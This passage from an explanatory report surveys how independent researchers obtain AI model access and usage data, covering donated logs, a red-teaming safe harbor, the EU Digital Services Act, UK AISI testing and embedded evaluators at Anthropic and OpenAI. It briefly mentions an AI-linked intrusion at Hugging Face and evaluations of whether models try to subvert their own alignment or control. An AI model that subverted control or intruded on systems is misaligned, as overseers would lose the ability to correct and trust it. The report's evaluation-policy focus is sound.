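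Users can also hand over their own records. Stella Laurenzo's audit of her Claude Code sessions used such records, and European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Donated logs are real conversations from the product, but someone who believes a chatbot harmed them has a stronger reason to donate than a satisfied user. Researchers can therefore use these logs to study how a failure unfolds, but not to estimate how common it is.

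Researchers who work independently of a platform can still be sued or lose access to it. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to collect political advertisements. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who study their models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies would also stop suspending these researchers' accounts, and would use independent reviewers or an appeals process to distinguish research from abuse. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

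The proposal would be easy to adopt and would remove a real deterrent, because testing whether a model helps with fraud looks a lot like committing fraud. But it depends on the company keeping its promise, and it wouldn't give anybody access to logs. It also differs from the protection Strauss and colleagues have in mind, which would shield companies that share data.

### Free use of the product

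AI labs run programmes that give academics free or cheap access to their models. The largest so far is probably OpenAI's. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab*, the company began giving selected researchers the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription in summer 2026, starting with 10,000 people and rising to 100,000 through 2027.

The programme saves scientists money but doesn't help anyone study deployment. Participants can use ChatGPT, but they can't inspect its weights, and the programme doesn't give them other users' conversations. IBTimes UK also reports that critics suspect the programme mainly serves to make researchers dependent on OpenAI's tools. Even if the critics are right, academics who test models through an API benefit from lower bills.

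### A legal right to data in Europe

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from very large online platforms and search engines. Companies cannot withdraw this right. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

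It was long unclear whether any of this applied to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot with that status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web to respond to prompts, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

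It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the duties, including access to data, as applying to the search function, which only some ChatGPT users use. They expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the open questions. A study of how ChatGPT answers questions about an election would probably qualify whether the duty covers all of ChatGPT or only search. A study of emotional reliance might not qualify if the duty covers only search, since someone can confide in a chatbot for months without triggering a web search. But the risks that OpenAI must now assess include harm to users' mental well-being, which is hard to study from search queries alone.

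The extra obligations don't apply until January 2027, so nobody has been able to test them on OpenAI yet. The record with older platforms is mixed. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which shows that the rules can be enforced but that a company may resist them for years. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global revenue. The obligations may also extend to other AI companies. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* stresses that the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what it is called, so an assistant with web search and 45 million monthly users in the EU could meet the same test. Products below that size, including most of those that deployers build, are outside Article 40.

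### Early access for a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, but these agreements guarantee little. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

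Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro by the time its article was published. AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so its access varied by model and over time.

The British government announced in October that the access problem was over. AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as the reversal of an American policy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal. When reporters asked whether it would last, he said that a country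 relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models, so smaller institutes and universities are unlikely to get firmer guarantees. Testers with early access also get only the model, not records of how people use it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The case for this access rests largely on that summer's incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the intrusion at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a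 model alone also cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring of internal use.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's statement of 15 October lists independence among its requirements, including that an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. That day it also announced an arrangement that looks much closer to the pledge, in which METR, a non-profit group that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like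 access and would publish its results.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The table shows what each of its four assessors will do.

| Assessor | Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control | Two public reports; may explain the limits of its work |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
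| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, but they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and their report will list any refusals. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

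Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contact Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

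Employees may also hesitate to talk. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, officially for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak was a core contributor to the deployment-simulation study.

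The pledges were voluntary, as are the arrangements based on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may have little effect if evaluators don't get enough access or companies ignore their findings. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. That seems fair, though the pilots had barely started by the end of November, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

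OpenAI's first assessments cover training, internal tests and internal use. They are not designed to check how ChatGPT behaves with customers, so the company's published rates of emotional reliance or invented facts will still rest on its own measurements. An outside researcher who wants to verify those rates may do better to apply to the Irish regulator, which oversees ChatGPT under the DSA, once the new duties begin in January.
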